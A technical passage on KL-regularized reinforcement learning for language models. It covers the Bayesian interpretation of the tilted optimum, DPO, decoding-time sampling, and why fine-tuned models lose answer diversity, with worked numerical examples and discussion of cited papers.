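For a prompt $x$, the penalty on a complete answer $y$ is the sum of one log-ratio per token, as for any trajectory. In the common implementation, described in *Safe RLHF* (2023), the reward model scores the complete answer, the learner receives this score on the last token, and the penalty applies at every token.

With this arrangement, the penalty for a token is immediate, but its benefit may come hundreds of tokens later. The learner has to work out which early tokens made a good ending more likely, and there is a formula for this at the exact optimum.

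### The optimal next token

Let $s$ be a prefix, meaning the prompt and the tokens written so far. Define $Z(s)$ as the reference's average of exponentiated reward over all completions of that prefix:

$$Z(s)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0(\cdot|s)}\big[e^{r(y)/\beta}\big].$$

The optimal policy for whole answers is the tilted distribution. To find its probability of adding token $a$ after $s$, sum its probabilities for all answers that begin with $sa$ and divide by the sum for all answers that begin with $s$. Before normalization, the answers that begin with $s$ have a total weight of $\pi_0(s)Z(s)$, and those that begin with $sa$ have a total weight of $\pi_0(s)\,\pi_0(a|s)\,Z(sa)$. Dividing gives

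$$\pi^*(a|s)=\pi_0(a|s)\,\frac{Z(sa)}{Z(s)}.$$

A token gains probability exactly when it raises $Z$. Multiplying the ratios over a whole answer cancels everything except the last numerator, $e^{r/\beta}$, and the first denominator, $Z(x)$. This recovers the tilted distribution.

Averaging over the next token also gives

$$Z(s)=\sum_a\pi_0(a|s)\,Z(sa).$$

This is Todorov's linear equation for desirability, with the pretrained model as the passive dynamics and a reward only at the end of the text. $Z(s)$ is the desirability of a prefix, and $\beta\log Z(s)$ is its soft value.

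Suppose the reference starts an answer with token A with probability 0.8 and with token B with probability 0.2. The second token is y with probability 0.1 after A and 0.5 after B, and otherwise n. An answer that ends in y has a reward of 2, an answer that ends in n has none, and $\beta=1$. Then

$$Z(\mathrm{A})=0.9+0.1e^2\approx1.639,\qquad Z(\mathrm{B})=0.5+0.5e^2\approx4.195,$$

and before the first token $Z=0.8\cdot1.639+0.2\cdot4.195\approx2.150$.

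| Choice | Reference | Z before | Z after | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A first | 0.80 | 2.150 | 1.639 | 0.610 |
| B first | 0.20 | 2.150 | 4.195 | 0.390 |
| y after A | 0.10 | 1.639 | 7.389 | 0.451 |
| y after B | 0.50 | 4.195 | 7.389 | 0.881 |

Neither A nor B has a reward of its own, but the optimal policy nearly doubles the probability of B because y is more likely after B than after A. It raises the overall probability of y from 0.18 to 0.62. A policy that adjusted only the second token would leave the probability of A at 0.8 and reach an objective value of 0.682, compared with $\log2.150\approx0.766$ for the optimal policy.

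Computing $Z(s)$ for a prefix means averaging over every possible completion. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models* (2019) contrasts two ways to define a distribution over text. An autoregressive model normalizes the probabilities of each next token, so it is easy to sample from. An energy-based model gives every complete text a positive weight and normalizes once over all of them. The tilted distribution is energy-based, and converting it into next-token probabilities requires $Z$ for every prefix.

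Training approximates that conversion. PPO learns an estimate of future reward alongside the policy, whereas *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) learns a value for every next token. The two methods reached similar rewards on a summarization task and a dialogue task, even though the settings had been tuned for PPO.

### The argument of Korbak, Perez and Buckley

Korbak and colleagues argue that Bayesian inference describes this procedure better than reinforcement learning does. They treat the pretrained model as the prior. The hypotheses are texts, not settings of the network's weights, and the prior probability of a text $x$ is $\pi_0(x)$.

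The evidence is the observation that $O=1$, where $O$ is the optimality variable from control as inference. The reward sets the probability of $O=1$ for a text $x$ to $e^{r(x)/\beta}$, where no reward exceeds zero, and the posterior given $O=1$ is the tilted distribution. In the two-token example, subtracting 2 from every reward makes the rewards 0 and −2. A sample from the reference then has $O=1$ with probability $P(O=1)=2.150/e^2\approx0.291$.

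Third, training can be described as variational inference over the distributions the network can represent. The KL-regularized objective, divided by $\beta$, is a lower bound on $\log P(O=1)$, and raising it brings the policy closer to the posterior. In the example with shifted rewards, this bound is −1.64 for the reference policy and reaches its maximum, $\log P(O=1)=\log 0.291\approx-1.23$, for the optimal policy.

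Korbak and colleagues conclude from these steps that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. It treats the model as a policy that should pick the best output, while they regard it as a generative model that should produce varied text. They say that even with a perfect reward, we would not want a model that writes only the best text. In their account, the KL penalty turns reward maximization into inference, so it needs no separate justification.

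They also see a practical benefit in separating modeling, the choice of a target distribution, from inference, the attempt to approximate it. When a model is disappointing, the target may have been bad, or training may have failed to approximate a good one, and these problems have different remedies.

Their example of modeling is a chatbot that must never curse. The target distribution is $\pi_0(x)$ multiplied by an indicator $b(x)$ and renormalized. The printed definition sets $b(x)$ to 1 if the text contains a curse and 0 otherwise, which would produce a chatbot that always curses. The next sentence makes clear that the cases should be reversed. The appendix similarly mislabels $P(O=1)$, the probability that a sample is inoffensive, as the average offensiveness of the model.

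### Whose prior?

The probabilities that a pretrained model assigns to texts are a reasonable prior for what people write, but not necessarily for what an assistant should write. Designers usually adjust the reference model before reinforcement learning, which suggests that they do not consider the pretrained model a reasonable prior for an assistant.

Ziegler and colleagues, for instance, trained their reference model further on books for the style tasks. They also sharpened its next-token probabilities by dividing the logits by 0.7. In the two-token example, this alone would raise the probability of A from 0.80 to 0.88. Jaques and colleagues tried a weighted average of several dialogue models as the reference. These are sensible engineering choices, but changing the reference model changes the posterior even when the evidence is the same.

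The prior can also change between rounds. In *Safe RLHF*, the model produced by the first round becomes the reference for the second, and *Equilibrate RLHF* (2025) describes such resets as common practice. Using one round's posterior as the next round's prior is correct Bayesian updating if the new evidence is independent of the old. If the reward model was also trained on the earlier comparisons, the procedure counts them twice. If the reward is unchanged, resetting the reference has the same effect as lowering $\beta$, as with any moving reference.

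Some recent training has no prior in this sense. *DAPO* (2025) drops the KL term when training models to write long chains of reasoning, on the grounds that such a model has to move far from its starting point anyway. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and −1 otherwise, so conditioning on correctness would be well defined. But without the penalty, every policy that always answers correctly is optimal, including one that gives only a single solution to each problem. The conditional distribution is just one of these policies, and the objective does not favor it over the others.

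### When a reward is evidence

If the requirement is a yes-or-no property of the text, we can condition on it in the literal sense. In the example, if the answer must end in y, the probability that it begins with A is $0.08/0.18\approx0.44$ by Bayes' rule. The probability under the tilted distribution approaches this value as $\beta$ falls, from 0.61 at $\beta=1$ to 0.48 at $\beta=0.5$.

The Bayesian interpretation is also literal if the reward is the logarithm of a real probability and $\beta=1$. For example, if $r(x)$ is the log-probability that a reader finds $x$ inoffensive, then $e^{r(x)}$ is an ordinary likelihood, and the posterior is the distribution of texts given that the reader finds them inoffensive.

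Most rewards are not of this kind. The dialogue reward in Jaques and colleagues included a count of the "ha"s in a user's reply, and nobody had measured an event whose probability is the exponential of that count. We can always define an event $O$ with the required probabilities, but then we have stipulated the likelihood, and Bayes' rule adds nothing that was not already in the reward. The choice of reward can also be arbitrary. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* uses the raw score of a model of human preferences and says there is no good reason for this choice beyond precedent and simplicity.

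The coefficient determines how strong the evidence is, and designers choose it instead of inferring it. Korbak and colleagues set $\beta=1$ in their derivation and note that any other value can be absorbed into the reward, but this only moves the choice to the reward's scale. Ziegler and colleagues scaled rewards to a variance of 1 under the reference and used $\beta=0.1$ for summaries of news articles. If one summary's reward is a standard deviation above another's, the odds in its favor rise by a factor of $e^{10}\approx22{,}000$. With the $\beta=0.03$ they used for Reddit posts, the factor is about $3\times10^{14}$. Yet when Ziegler and colleagues judged sets of four samples themselves, they agreed on the best one only about 60% of the time, so such judgments are far weaker evidence than these factors imply.

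The coefficient $\beta$ has a concrete interpretation when the training reward is the log of a probability. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) passes the reward through a log-sigmoid, $\log\sigma(u)$ with $\sigma(u)=1/(1+e^{-u})$, before training. In the Bradley–Terry model, $\sigma(r(x)-r_0)$ is the probability that a person prefers $x$ to a baseline answer with reward $r_0$. If the training reward is the log of this probability, $\beta=1$ corresponds to conditioning on one person's preference. At $\beta=0.1$ the likelihood is $\sigma^{10}$, as if ten people had independently preferred $x$. The designer still chooses the number of hypothetical preferences, but can compare it with the data.

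### Is reinforcement learning the wrong frame?

Korbak and colleagues support their conclusion with what they call a double dissociation. Maximizing reward without a divergence leads to degenerate text, while minimizing a divergence without reinforcement learning works well, as in generative distributional control, which trains a model toward a similar target by minimizing the forward KL. They cite *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2022) for the point that the forward KL objective is not equivalent to reinforcement learning, because it averages over texts from the target instead of the policy. They infer that KL-regularized training succeeds because of the divergence, not the reward maximization.

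The comparison does show that plain reward maximization has the wrong optimum for anyone who wants varied text. Expected reward is linear in the policy's probabilities, so some deterministic policy always attains the maximum. Even a perfectly accurate reward for single texts therefore cannot express a preference for variety. A critic could reply that the designer should then reward sets of answers for being different, instead of relying on the pretrained model's variety.

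Korbak and colleagues argue that a full distribution is useful even when someone needs only one output, such as the best translation, because it carries information about the model's uncertainty and because methods that compare many sampled answers often do better than taking the single most probable one.

But neither the dissociation nor any experiment with the KL-regularized objective can establish which description of the objective is correct. Reward minus penalty differs only by a constant from $-\beta$ times the divergence from the tilted distribution, so both expressions have the same optimum and the same gradient.

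Each description is useful for different things. The Bayesian description makes the target explicit, so a designer can examine it before choosing an algorithm. Korbak and colleagues treat a whole text as one choice and say that language models have no notion of state, but Jaques and colleagues had already used the prefix as the state. Using the prefix this way leads to $Z(s)$ and to methods for giving early tokens credit for a good ending.

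KL-regularized fine-tuning is no longer equivalent to Bayesian inference when the model converses with users or calls tools with random results, because the optimum of the KL-regularized objective is then generally not the posterior. Reinforcement learning is the more general framework for such agents.

### The square-root relation

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* found that reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL from the initial policy. Korbak and colleagues list this as a regularity that their view did not yet explain, but the view does explain it in part. The posterior is the tilted distribution, which follows a square-root law for small tilts and, if rewards are Gaussian under the reference, for tilts of any size.

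Literal conditioning gives nearly the same line. The assistant paper compares its training curves with rejection sampling, in which one draws $N$ answers and keeps the best $k$, at a KL of about $\log(N/k)$. Keeping the best fraction amounts to conditioning on the event that the reward exceeds a threshold. For Gaussian rewards the results are:

| Fraction kept | Square root of KL | Gain in standard deviations |
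|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.52 | 1.75 |
| 1% | 2.15 | 2.67 |
| 0.01% | 3.03 | 3.96 |

The slope between neighboring rows is 1.45 both times, close to the $\sqrt2$ of the exact law.

The paper also reports roughly parallel curves for models of different sizes. A tilted distribution would produce this pattern if the reward had about the same spread under each model, because the slope depends only on that spread. The paper discusses whether fine-tuning teaches new skills or concentrates the model on behavior it already has, and tentatively links the straight part of the curve to concentration. Conditioning can only concentrate the model on existing behavior, since it reweights texts that the reference could already produce.

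However, the measured policies in that experiment were far from the posterior for its training objective. The KL coefficient was 0.001, so under that posterior one extra unit of reward would multiply a text's odds by $e^{1000}$. The policies along the curve resemble posteriors for much larger coefficients, if they resemble posteriors at all. The observed line shows the early part of training rather than the endpoint that the Bayesian account describes.

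### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, aims at the same target by fitting the policy directly to people's comparisons. With the inverted formula for the reward, the Bradley–Terry probability that a person prefers answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ becomes

$$\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_0(y_w|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_0(y_l|x)}\Big).$$

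DPO adjusts the policy to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. This is ordinary supervised learning on pairs of answers and needs no new samples from the policy. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) presents DPO as a consequence of the solution to KL control.

In the two-token example, people choose Ay over An with probability $\sigma(2)\approx0.88$. DPO matches this when the log-ratios of the two answers differ by 2. At the optimum, the log-ratios are $\log(0.610\cdot0.451/0.08)\approx1.23$ for Ay and $\log(0.610\cdot0.549/0.72)\approx-0.77$ for An. People split evenly between Ay and By, which have equal rewards, so the log-ratios of Ay and By must be equal. Such comparisons, together with the requirement that probabilities sum to 1, determine the whole policy, including the probability of 0.61 for A. The fitted next-token probabilities depend on the ratios of $Z$,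 even though DPO never estimates $Z$.

This requires enough comparisons to estimate how often people choose each answer. Suppose the data contain only one comparison between Ay and An, in which the person chose Ay. The loss then keeps falling as the difference in log-ratios grows beyond 2, and no finite difference minimizes it. DPO has no separate KL term to stop this, because the penalty enters only through the assumed form of the optimum. The coefficient $\beta$ then affects how fast the policy moves away from the reference but doesn't limit how far it moves.

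### Sampling from the posterior without training

Decoding-time methods can also reach the target by changing how the model generates text without changing its weights. Korbak and colleagues compare these methods to the sampling algorithms that statisticians use when a posterior has no convenient formula.

The simplest is rejection sampling, which draws an answer from the reference and accepts it with probability $e^{(r-r_{\max})/\beta}$, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward. If the answer is rejected, the method draws again. The accepted answers follow the tilted distribution exactly. In the example, an answer that ends in y is always accepted, and any other is accepted with probability $e^{-2}\approx0.14$. The overall acceptance rate is $P(O=1)=0.291$, so an accepted answer takes 3.4 draws on average. For a yes-or-no constraint, rejection sampling just discards unacceptable answers.

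Filtering discards many complete answers when acceptable ones are rare. A decoder can instead multiply the reference's next-token probabilities by estimates of $Z(sa)$ at every step. If the estimates are exact, this also samples from the tilted distribution, without rejecting any answers. Errors in the estimates change the sampling probabilities. If the estimate of $Z(\mathrm{B})$ were 3 instead of 4.195, the decoder would choose A with probability 0.69 instead of 0.61. Such errors can accumulate over a long text.

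Training takes a lot of computation up front, but generating each answer afterward takes little. Decoding-time methods need extra computation for every answer, but they let a designer try out a reward and a coefficient before training. If exact samples from the tilted distribution are unsatisfactory, better optimization will not help, and the designer has to change the reward, the reference or $\beta$.

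## Why fine-tuned language models lose diversity despite the penalty

Language models often give less varied answers after reinforcement learning, even when training includes a KL penalty. There are three possible causes. The policy that maximizes the objective may itself concentrate on a few answers. Training may fail to produce that policy, because the network cannot represent it or the optimizer does not reach it. Finally, the penalty may be absent, or its reference policy may change during training.

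### When the optimum is already concentrated

Suppose a math problem has two correct solutions. The reference model gives the common one with probability 0.09, the rare one with probability 0.01 and a wrong answer with probability 0.90. Correct answers have a reward of 1 and wrong ones a reward of 0. The optimal policies are:

| Policy | Common solution | Rare solution | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
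| Reference | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| Optimum, β = 1 | 0.209 | 0.023 | 0.768 |
| Optimum, β = 0.23 | 0.806 | 0.090 | 0.104 |
| Optimum, β = 0.1 | 0.900 | 0.100 | 0.0004 |

The two solutions have equal rewards, so their odds stay at 9 to 1 for every $\beta$, even though a weaker penalty removes more wrong answers. The full support that *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* relies on doesn't even out the odds either. For example, if the reference gave the common solution a probability of 0.1 and the rare one a probability of one in a million, the optimum would produce the rare one at most once in about 100,000 answers.

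GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue from such cases that a model can lose diversity by solving its training problem correctly. They also consider unequal rewards. Answers $a$ and $b$ are equally likely under the optimal policy only if

$$\beta=\frac{r(b)-r(a)}{\log\pi_0(a)-\log\pi_0(b)}.$$

If a grader gives the rare solution a reward of 1.1 instead of 1, the two solutions are equally likely at $\beta\approx0.046$. The common solution is 3.3 times as likely as the rare one at $\beta=0.1$, but the rare one is 16 times as likely as the common one at $\beta=0.02$. At $\beta=0.001$, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a commonly used value, a reward difference of 0.1 multiplies the odds in favor of the rare solution by $e^{100}$.

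*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* concludes in its later conference abstract that, under common settings, the objective itself causes the collapse, whatever algorithm optimizes it. Whether the collapse occurs depends on the reference policy. If the reference gave each of the two solutions a probability of 0.05, the optimum at $\beta=0.1$ would give each almost exactly 0.5.

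A concentrated optimum also fails to explain the well-known drop in pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ answers is correct. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, notes that for large $k$, pass@k sometimes falls below the original model's level. With pass-or-fail rewards, the exact optimum raises the probability of every correct answer, including rare ones, so it cannot cause this drop on the problems it was optimized for. In the example, the chance of seeing the rare solution in ten attempts rises from 10% to 65%. If pass@k falls on training problems, training has missed the optimum. On new problems, the cause may also be poor generalization.

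Entropy can mislead in the opposite direction. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, split a policy's entropy into three parts. If $\rho$ is the probability of a correct answer, then

$$H(\pi)=h(\rho)+\rho H^{+}+(1-\rho)H^{-},$$

where $h(\rho)$ is the entropy of being right or wrong, and $H^{+}$ and $H^{-}$ are the entropies among correct and among wrong answers. Suppose the wrong answers in the example are 100 equally likely mistakes. Moving from the reference to the optimum at $\beta=0.1$ then cuts the entropy from 4.50 to 0.33 nats, although the mix of correct solutions has not changed at all. Huang and colleagues found that wrong answers usually had several times the entropy of correct ones, so some of the entropy lost in training comes from making fewer mistakes.

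### Changing the reward to change the optimum

If the optimum favors the common solution too much, a designer can change the reward. GX-Chen and colleagues propose Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). It picks the answer $z$ that the reference finds most likely among those with a reward above some threshold. Every other answer $y$ above the threshold then receives the reward

$$\bar r(y)=r(z)+\beta\log\frac{\pi_0(z)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

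The extra term cancels the difference between the solutions' probabilities under the reference policy. In the example, the rare solution receives a reward of $1+0.1\log9\approx1.22$, and the optimal policy gives each solution a probability of almost 0.5.

MARA was tested on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model, with a reward model for answers to open-ended questions. The original model gave an average of 4.01 functionally distinct answers, compared with 3.88 after training with RLOO, an ordinary policy-gradient method, and 4.14 or 4.62 with MARA, depending on the direction of the KL penalty. The standard errors were about 0.25, so only the higher MARA figure is clearly above RLOO's. Every training method reduced diversity of meaning, measured by comparing the answers' embeddings.

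Giving all good answers equal probability is also a questionable goal for long texts. A correct proof has many awkward phrasings and few natural ones, so a uniform distribution over them would mostly produce awkward proofs. The method depends on a reward that already separates the natural phrasings from the awkward ones.

### How training drifts away from the optimum

GX-Chen and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter model to output either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. With the ordinary reward, all but one of the runs eventually produced only one number, usually 1, which the original model favored. The exact optimum would have kept the original model's odds of 1 versus 2. A concentrated optimum can explain why runs settled on 1, but not why some settled on 2.

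Gradient ascent can produce this kind of collapse by itself. Suppose the model in the math example has one logit for each of the three outcomes and follows the exact gradient of expected reward, with no penalty. Each logit changes at a rate equal to the outcome's probability times its reward minus the average reward, or $p(r-\bar r)$. At the start, the rate is $0.09\cdot0.9=0.081$ for the common solution and $0.01\cdot0.9=0.009$ for the rare one. The common solution starts out 9 times as likely as the rare one and is about 240 times as likely once the model is right 99% of the time. Every always-correct policy has the same expected reward, so the imbalance comes from the path that training takes.

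A penalty would eventually bring the odds back to 9 to 1, but the incentive is weak. At $\beta=0.1$, a policy that always gives the common solution has an objective value of 0.759, compared with 0.770 for the optimal policy.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability. If the denominator stays fixed during each gradient step, the average gradient is $\sum_y r(y)\nabla\log\pi(y)$, and both solutions have equal weight in it, however often the model samples them. Without a penalty, training makes each outcome's probability proportional to its reward, so each solution gets a probability of 0.5. The paper uses the KL penalty only to keep the model near its reference.

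Random noise also reduces diversity. Huang and colleagues analyze a model that repeatedly samples its own answers and learns to imitate them, as if every answer had a reward of 1. The updates have no preferred direction. Suppose two answers start at 50% each, and a random update makes the split 60 to 40 in favor of one or the other. Each answer's probability is still 50% on average, but the entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.673 in either case. Huang and colleagues prove that the expected entropy falls whenever entropy is a concave function of the network's weights along the possible updates. They also observed the decline on grade-school math problems, even when every answer had a reward of −1.

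This may explain a result from Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*. They trained a one-layer transformer to find routes through a random graph of 100 nodes, where each possible edge existed with probability 0.15. The model first imitated ten random-walk routes for each training pair of start and destination. It then learned by policy gradient with a reward of 1 for a valid route. Its routes became less varied throughout training, even after it had reached 100% accuracy on the training pairs.

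Wang and colleagues prove that this kind of training, without a penalty, has the same loss as imitating the model's own correct routes. Once every route is correct, the training is exactly the self-imitation that Huang and colleagues analyzed. Adding a KL penalty preserved diversity but reduced accuracy. Another remedy is to subtract the average reward of a group of answers from each answer's reward, as GRPO does. The update is then zero when all answers in the group are correct. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, such baselines slowed the loss of entropy.

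### Reverse and forward KL

Many papers attribute the loss of diversity to the direction of the KL divergence. Training can minimize either the reverse divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|p)$ or the forward divergence $\mathrm{KL}(p\|\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the policy and $p$ is the target distribution. The choice matters most when the policy cannot match the target.

Take the robot that steers to about $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, with a standard deviation of 0.1 around each value, and approximate this target with a single Gaussian:

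| Approximation | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian on one peak, standard deviation 0.1 | 0.69 | 99.3 |
| Gaussian centered at 0, standard deviation about 1 | 18.2 | 1.61 |

Reverse KL averages over the policy's actions, so missing one peak adds only $\log 2$ nats to the divergence. Forward KL averages over the target, so missing a peak makes the divergence extremely large, and the best fit is a broad Gaussian that often steers straight ahead. *Importance Weighted Score Matching for Diffusion Samplers with Enhanced Mode Coverage* (2025) illustrates the same contrast and notes that reverse KL has a separate local minimum at each peak. Researchers therefore call reverse KL mode-seeking and forward KL mode-covering.

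GX-Chen and colleagues point out that these labels describe restricted families of distributions. A policy that can match both peaks brings either divergence to zero. They also distinguish a forward-KL penalty from a forward-KL objective. With the penalty $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\|\pi)$ and $\beta=0.1$, the optimal policy in the math example gives the common solution a probability of 0.82, the rare one 0.09 and wrong answers 0.09. The odds of the common solution over the rare one are still 9 to 1, and the model answers wrongly far more often than with the usual penalty.

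*A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2021) developed generative distributional control, which uses a forward-KL objective. The designer defines a target distribution $p$, then trains the model to imitate samples from it. Sampling directly from $p$ is usually impractical, so the method samples answers from the current policy, or an earlier version of it, and weights each answer by $p(y)/q(y)$, where $q$ is the distribution that produced the answer.

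Suppose the target gives the common solution a probability of 0.9 and the rare one 0.1, but the policy gives them 0.899 and 0.001. Samples of the common solution then have a weight of about 1, those of the rare one 100, and wrong answers 0. An answer that the policy samples too rarely therefore counts for more when it appears. However, the rare solution appears only about once in 1,000 samples, so the updates are noisy, and the weighting has no effect on an answer that the policy never samples.

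### Pass-or-fail rewards and limited networks

Dymetman argues that the natural target for pass-or-fail rewards is the reference policy conditioned on success. Conditioning removes the wrong answers and renormalizes the rest, so the two solutions in the example get probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. Among all policies that are always correct, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the reference, which is $\log10\approx2.30$ nats in the example. The tilted distribution approaches it as $\beta$ falls to zero.

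But training cannot directly minimize a language model's reverse KL to this target. A model with an ordinary output layer gives every wrong answer some positive probability, while the target gives it zero, so the divergence is infinite for good and bad models alike. The divergence in the other direction is finite, and from the conditioned reference to the optimum at $\beta=0.1$ it is only 0.0004 nats.

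Dymetman calls this a structural impossibility, but the infinity is a minor obstacle by itself, since the usual objective has an almost identical target. The greater difficulty arises when the network can represent neither target. At $\beta=0.1$, a policy that always gives the common solution falls short of the best objective value by 0.011, while one that keeps the 9-to-1 mix but makes mistakes 5% of the time falls short by 0.019. If training could reach only these two policies, the objective would favor the one that had lost the rare solution. As $\beta$ falls, accuracy counts even more relative to preserving the mix.

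Dymetman demonstrates this with sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, which are correct if the first and last tokens match. The reference is correct about 35% of the time. The trained model chooses its last token from the middle one alone, so it cannot remember the first. He optimized the objective exactly for several values of $\beta$:

| β | Entropy in nats | Most likely sequences |
|---|---|---|
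| 0.5 | 2.52 | 000 has 37%; the rest is spread widely |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 000 has 63%, 111 has 20%, 222 has 14% |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 000 has 97% |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 000 has 99.6% |

The conditioned reference spreads its probability over nine correct sequences, with an entropy of about 2.0 nats. A model can be correct without any memory by repeating one token, and small KL coefficients push training toward that solution.

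Dymetman presents forward KL as a way to avoid this collapse, and the model of the same type that minimizes forward KL stays much closer to the conditioned reference. But it is correct only about 39% of the time, barely better than the original, because it covers all nine correct sequences by also producing many incorrect ones. This type of model has no memory whichever divergence is used, so it either loses variety or makes mistakes.

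When Dymetman removed the restriction and the model could represent the target, the policy still collapsed at small $\beta$. Early in training, the steep gain from being correct drew it toward a single sequence. Starting training from a solution for a moderate $\beta$ greatly reduced the collapse. Dymetman also suggests choosing a target accuracy instead of $\beta$. Reaching 90% accuracy requires $\beta\approx0.23$ if the reference policy is correct 10% of the time, and $\beta\approx0.455$ if it is correct half the time.

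### A penalty only on the mix of correct answers

An ordinary KL penalty discourages two different changes, becoming more accurate and changing the mix of correct answers. Huang and colleagues propose a conditional KL penalty that applies only to the mix:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid\text{correct})\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid\text{correct})\big).$$

For any positive coefficient, the exact optimum is then the conditioned reference, which assigns probabilities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0 in the example. The reward removes all wrong answers, and the penalty keeps the 9-to-1 odds between the two correct ones. The divergence stays finite because it compares only correct answers.

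Huang and colleagues estimate the gradient by taking the log-ratio $\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ of each correct answer in a group and subtracting the group's average. If three correct answers have log-ratios of 0.5, 0.5 and −0.4, the average is 0.2, so the penalty makes the first two less likely and the third more likely. If all three log-ratios had risen equally, the penalty would have no effect.

Qwen3-1.7B-Base was trained on the MATH dataset with GRPO. A conditional penalty with a coefficient of 1 preserved the variety of correct answers about as well as an ordinary penalty with a coefficient of 0.3, and gave consistently higher accuracy. After 20 passes through the data, the model trained without any penalty had higher accuracy on problems like those in training, but did very badly on Apex2025, a set of much harder problems.

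The training settings list a single random seed, so the differences need replication. The method also needs at least two correct answers in a group. Each group has four answers, and a model that is right 10% of the time gets two or more correct in only about 5% of groups. The penalty would therefore rarely have an effect on hard problems early in training.

### Distribution matching in practice

*Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a different term to GRPO. The method, DMPO, gives each answer in a sampled group a target share proportional to $e^{r/\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is a temperature. It computes the policy's shares from the average log-probability per token and penalizes the squared difference between the two sets of shares. Li and colleagues motivate this as an approximation to forward KL, but chose squared error because its gradients are more stable.

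They tested it on hard combinatorial problems, such as finding short tours through a set of cities. The score compares each solution with a heuristic solver's and is zero for invalid solutions.

| Test | GRPO | DMPO |
|---|---|---|
| Combinatorial problems with images | 38.4 | 43.1 |
| Combinatorial problems in text | 40.1 | 43.9 |
| Mathematics, average accuracy on six benchmarks | 42.5 | 44.5 |

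The new term alone reached 38.5 on the problems with images, so most of the gain came from combining it with GRPO. These scores measure the quality of solutions, not their variety, and Li and colleagues report that DMPO's policies had lower entropy than GRPO's. The results support DMPO as a training method more than they support the explanation that it preserves diversity.

The per-token average also changes the target distribution. Li and colleagues claim that perfect matching would make the policy sample answers in proportion to $e^{r/\alpha}$. But if two 400-token answers differ by 0.1 in reward and $\alpha=1$, matching makes their average log-probabilities per token differ by 0.1. The log-odds between the complete answers are then 40 instead of 0.1, so the distribution is far more concentrated.

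*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found that a reverse-KL penalty worked better than a forward one for mathematical reasoning with Qwen3-1.7B-Base. It suggests this is because forward KL kept entropy higher than was useful, so more diversity is not always better.

Huang and colleagues compared forward and reverse KL in distillation, where a student model learns from a teacher. The forward-KL student imitated the teacher's answers, while the reverse-KL student generated its own answers and learned from the probabilities the teacher assigned to them. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks.

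| Student | Teacher | Before | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Same model after 50 steps of GRPO | 8.1 | 16.8 | 17.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Same model after 200 steps of GRPO | 8.1 | 26.1 | 26.6 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | JustRL | 53.6 | 72.9 | 72.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | JustRL | 15.3 | 47.5 | 3.2 |

Reverse KL did slightly better than imitation when the teacher was close to the student, but it failed badly in the last case. Huang and colleagues attribute both results to gradient noise. When the two models are identical, every log-ratio is zero and reverse KL produces no noise, while imitation still pushes the student toward whichever answers were sampled. When the student often generates answers to which the teacher assigns very low probability, the log-ratios become very large and the noise grows with them.

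The direction of the KL divergence may also affect what a model forgets. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that if a model already has several modes, forward KL pulls probability away from an old mode to cover the new target, while reverse KL can move another mode toward the target and leave the old one unchanged. The usual labels, "mode-covering" for forward KL and "mode-seeking" for reverse KL, would predict the opposite.

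### Estimating the penalty

A training program usually estimates the KL penalty from sampled tokens, and its choice of formula can change the direction of the divergence without anyone intending it. Two common estimators, for samples from the current policy, are

$$k_1=\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_0},\qquad k_3=\frac{\pi_0}{\pi}-1+\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_0}.$$

The estimators $k_1$ and $k_3$ both have an average of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)$. Suppose the reference walks forward with probability 0.9 and turns left with probability 0.1, while the policy does each half the time. Then $k_1$ is −0.588 for walking and 1.609 for turning, while $k_3$ is 0.212 for walking and 0.809 for turning. Both average 0.511, but $k_3$ is never negative and varies less.

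Subtracting $\beta k_1$ from the reward gives the correct policy gradient for the usual reverse-KL penalty. Adding $k_3$ to the loss and differentiating it with the samples held fixed instead gives an average gradient of $-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\nabla\log\pi]$, which is the gradient of the forward divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\|\pi)$. Doing the same with $k_1$ gives an average gradient of zero, so the penalty has no systematic effect. GX-Chen and colleagues note that GRPO may have estimated forward KL in this way by accident. If so, even perfect training would not produce the tilted distribution.

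*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* uses $k_1$ for the additional reason that it can be negative. The method rewards or penalizes each token based on the sum of the log-ratios of the tokens after it. Since $k_3$ is never negative, summing it could only penalize a token, while summing $k_1$ can also reward it.

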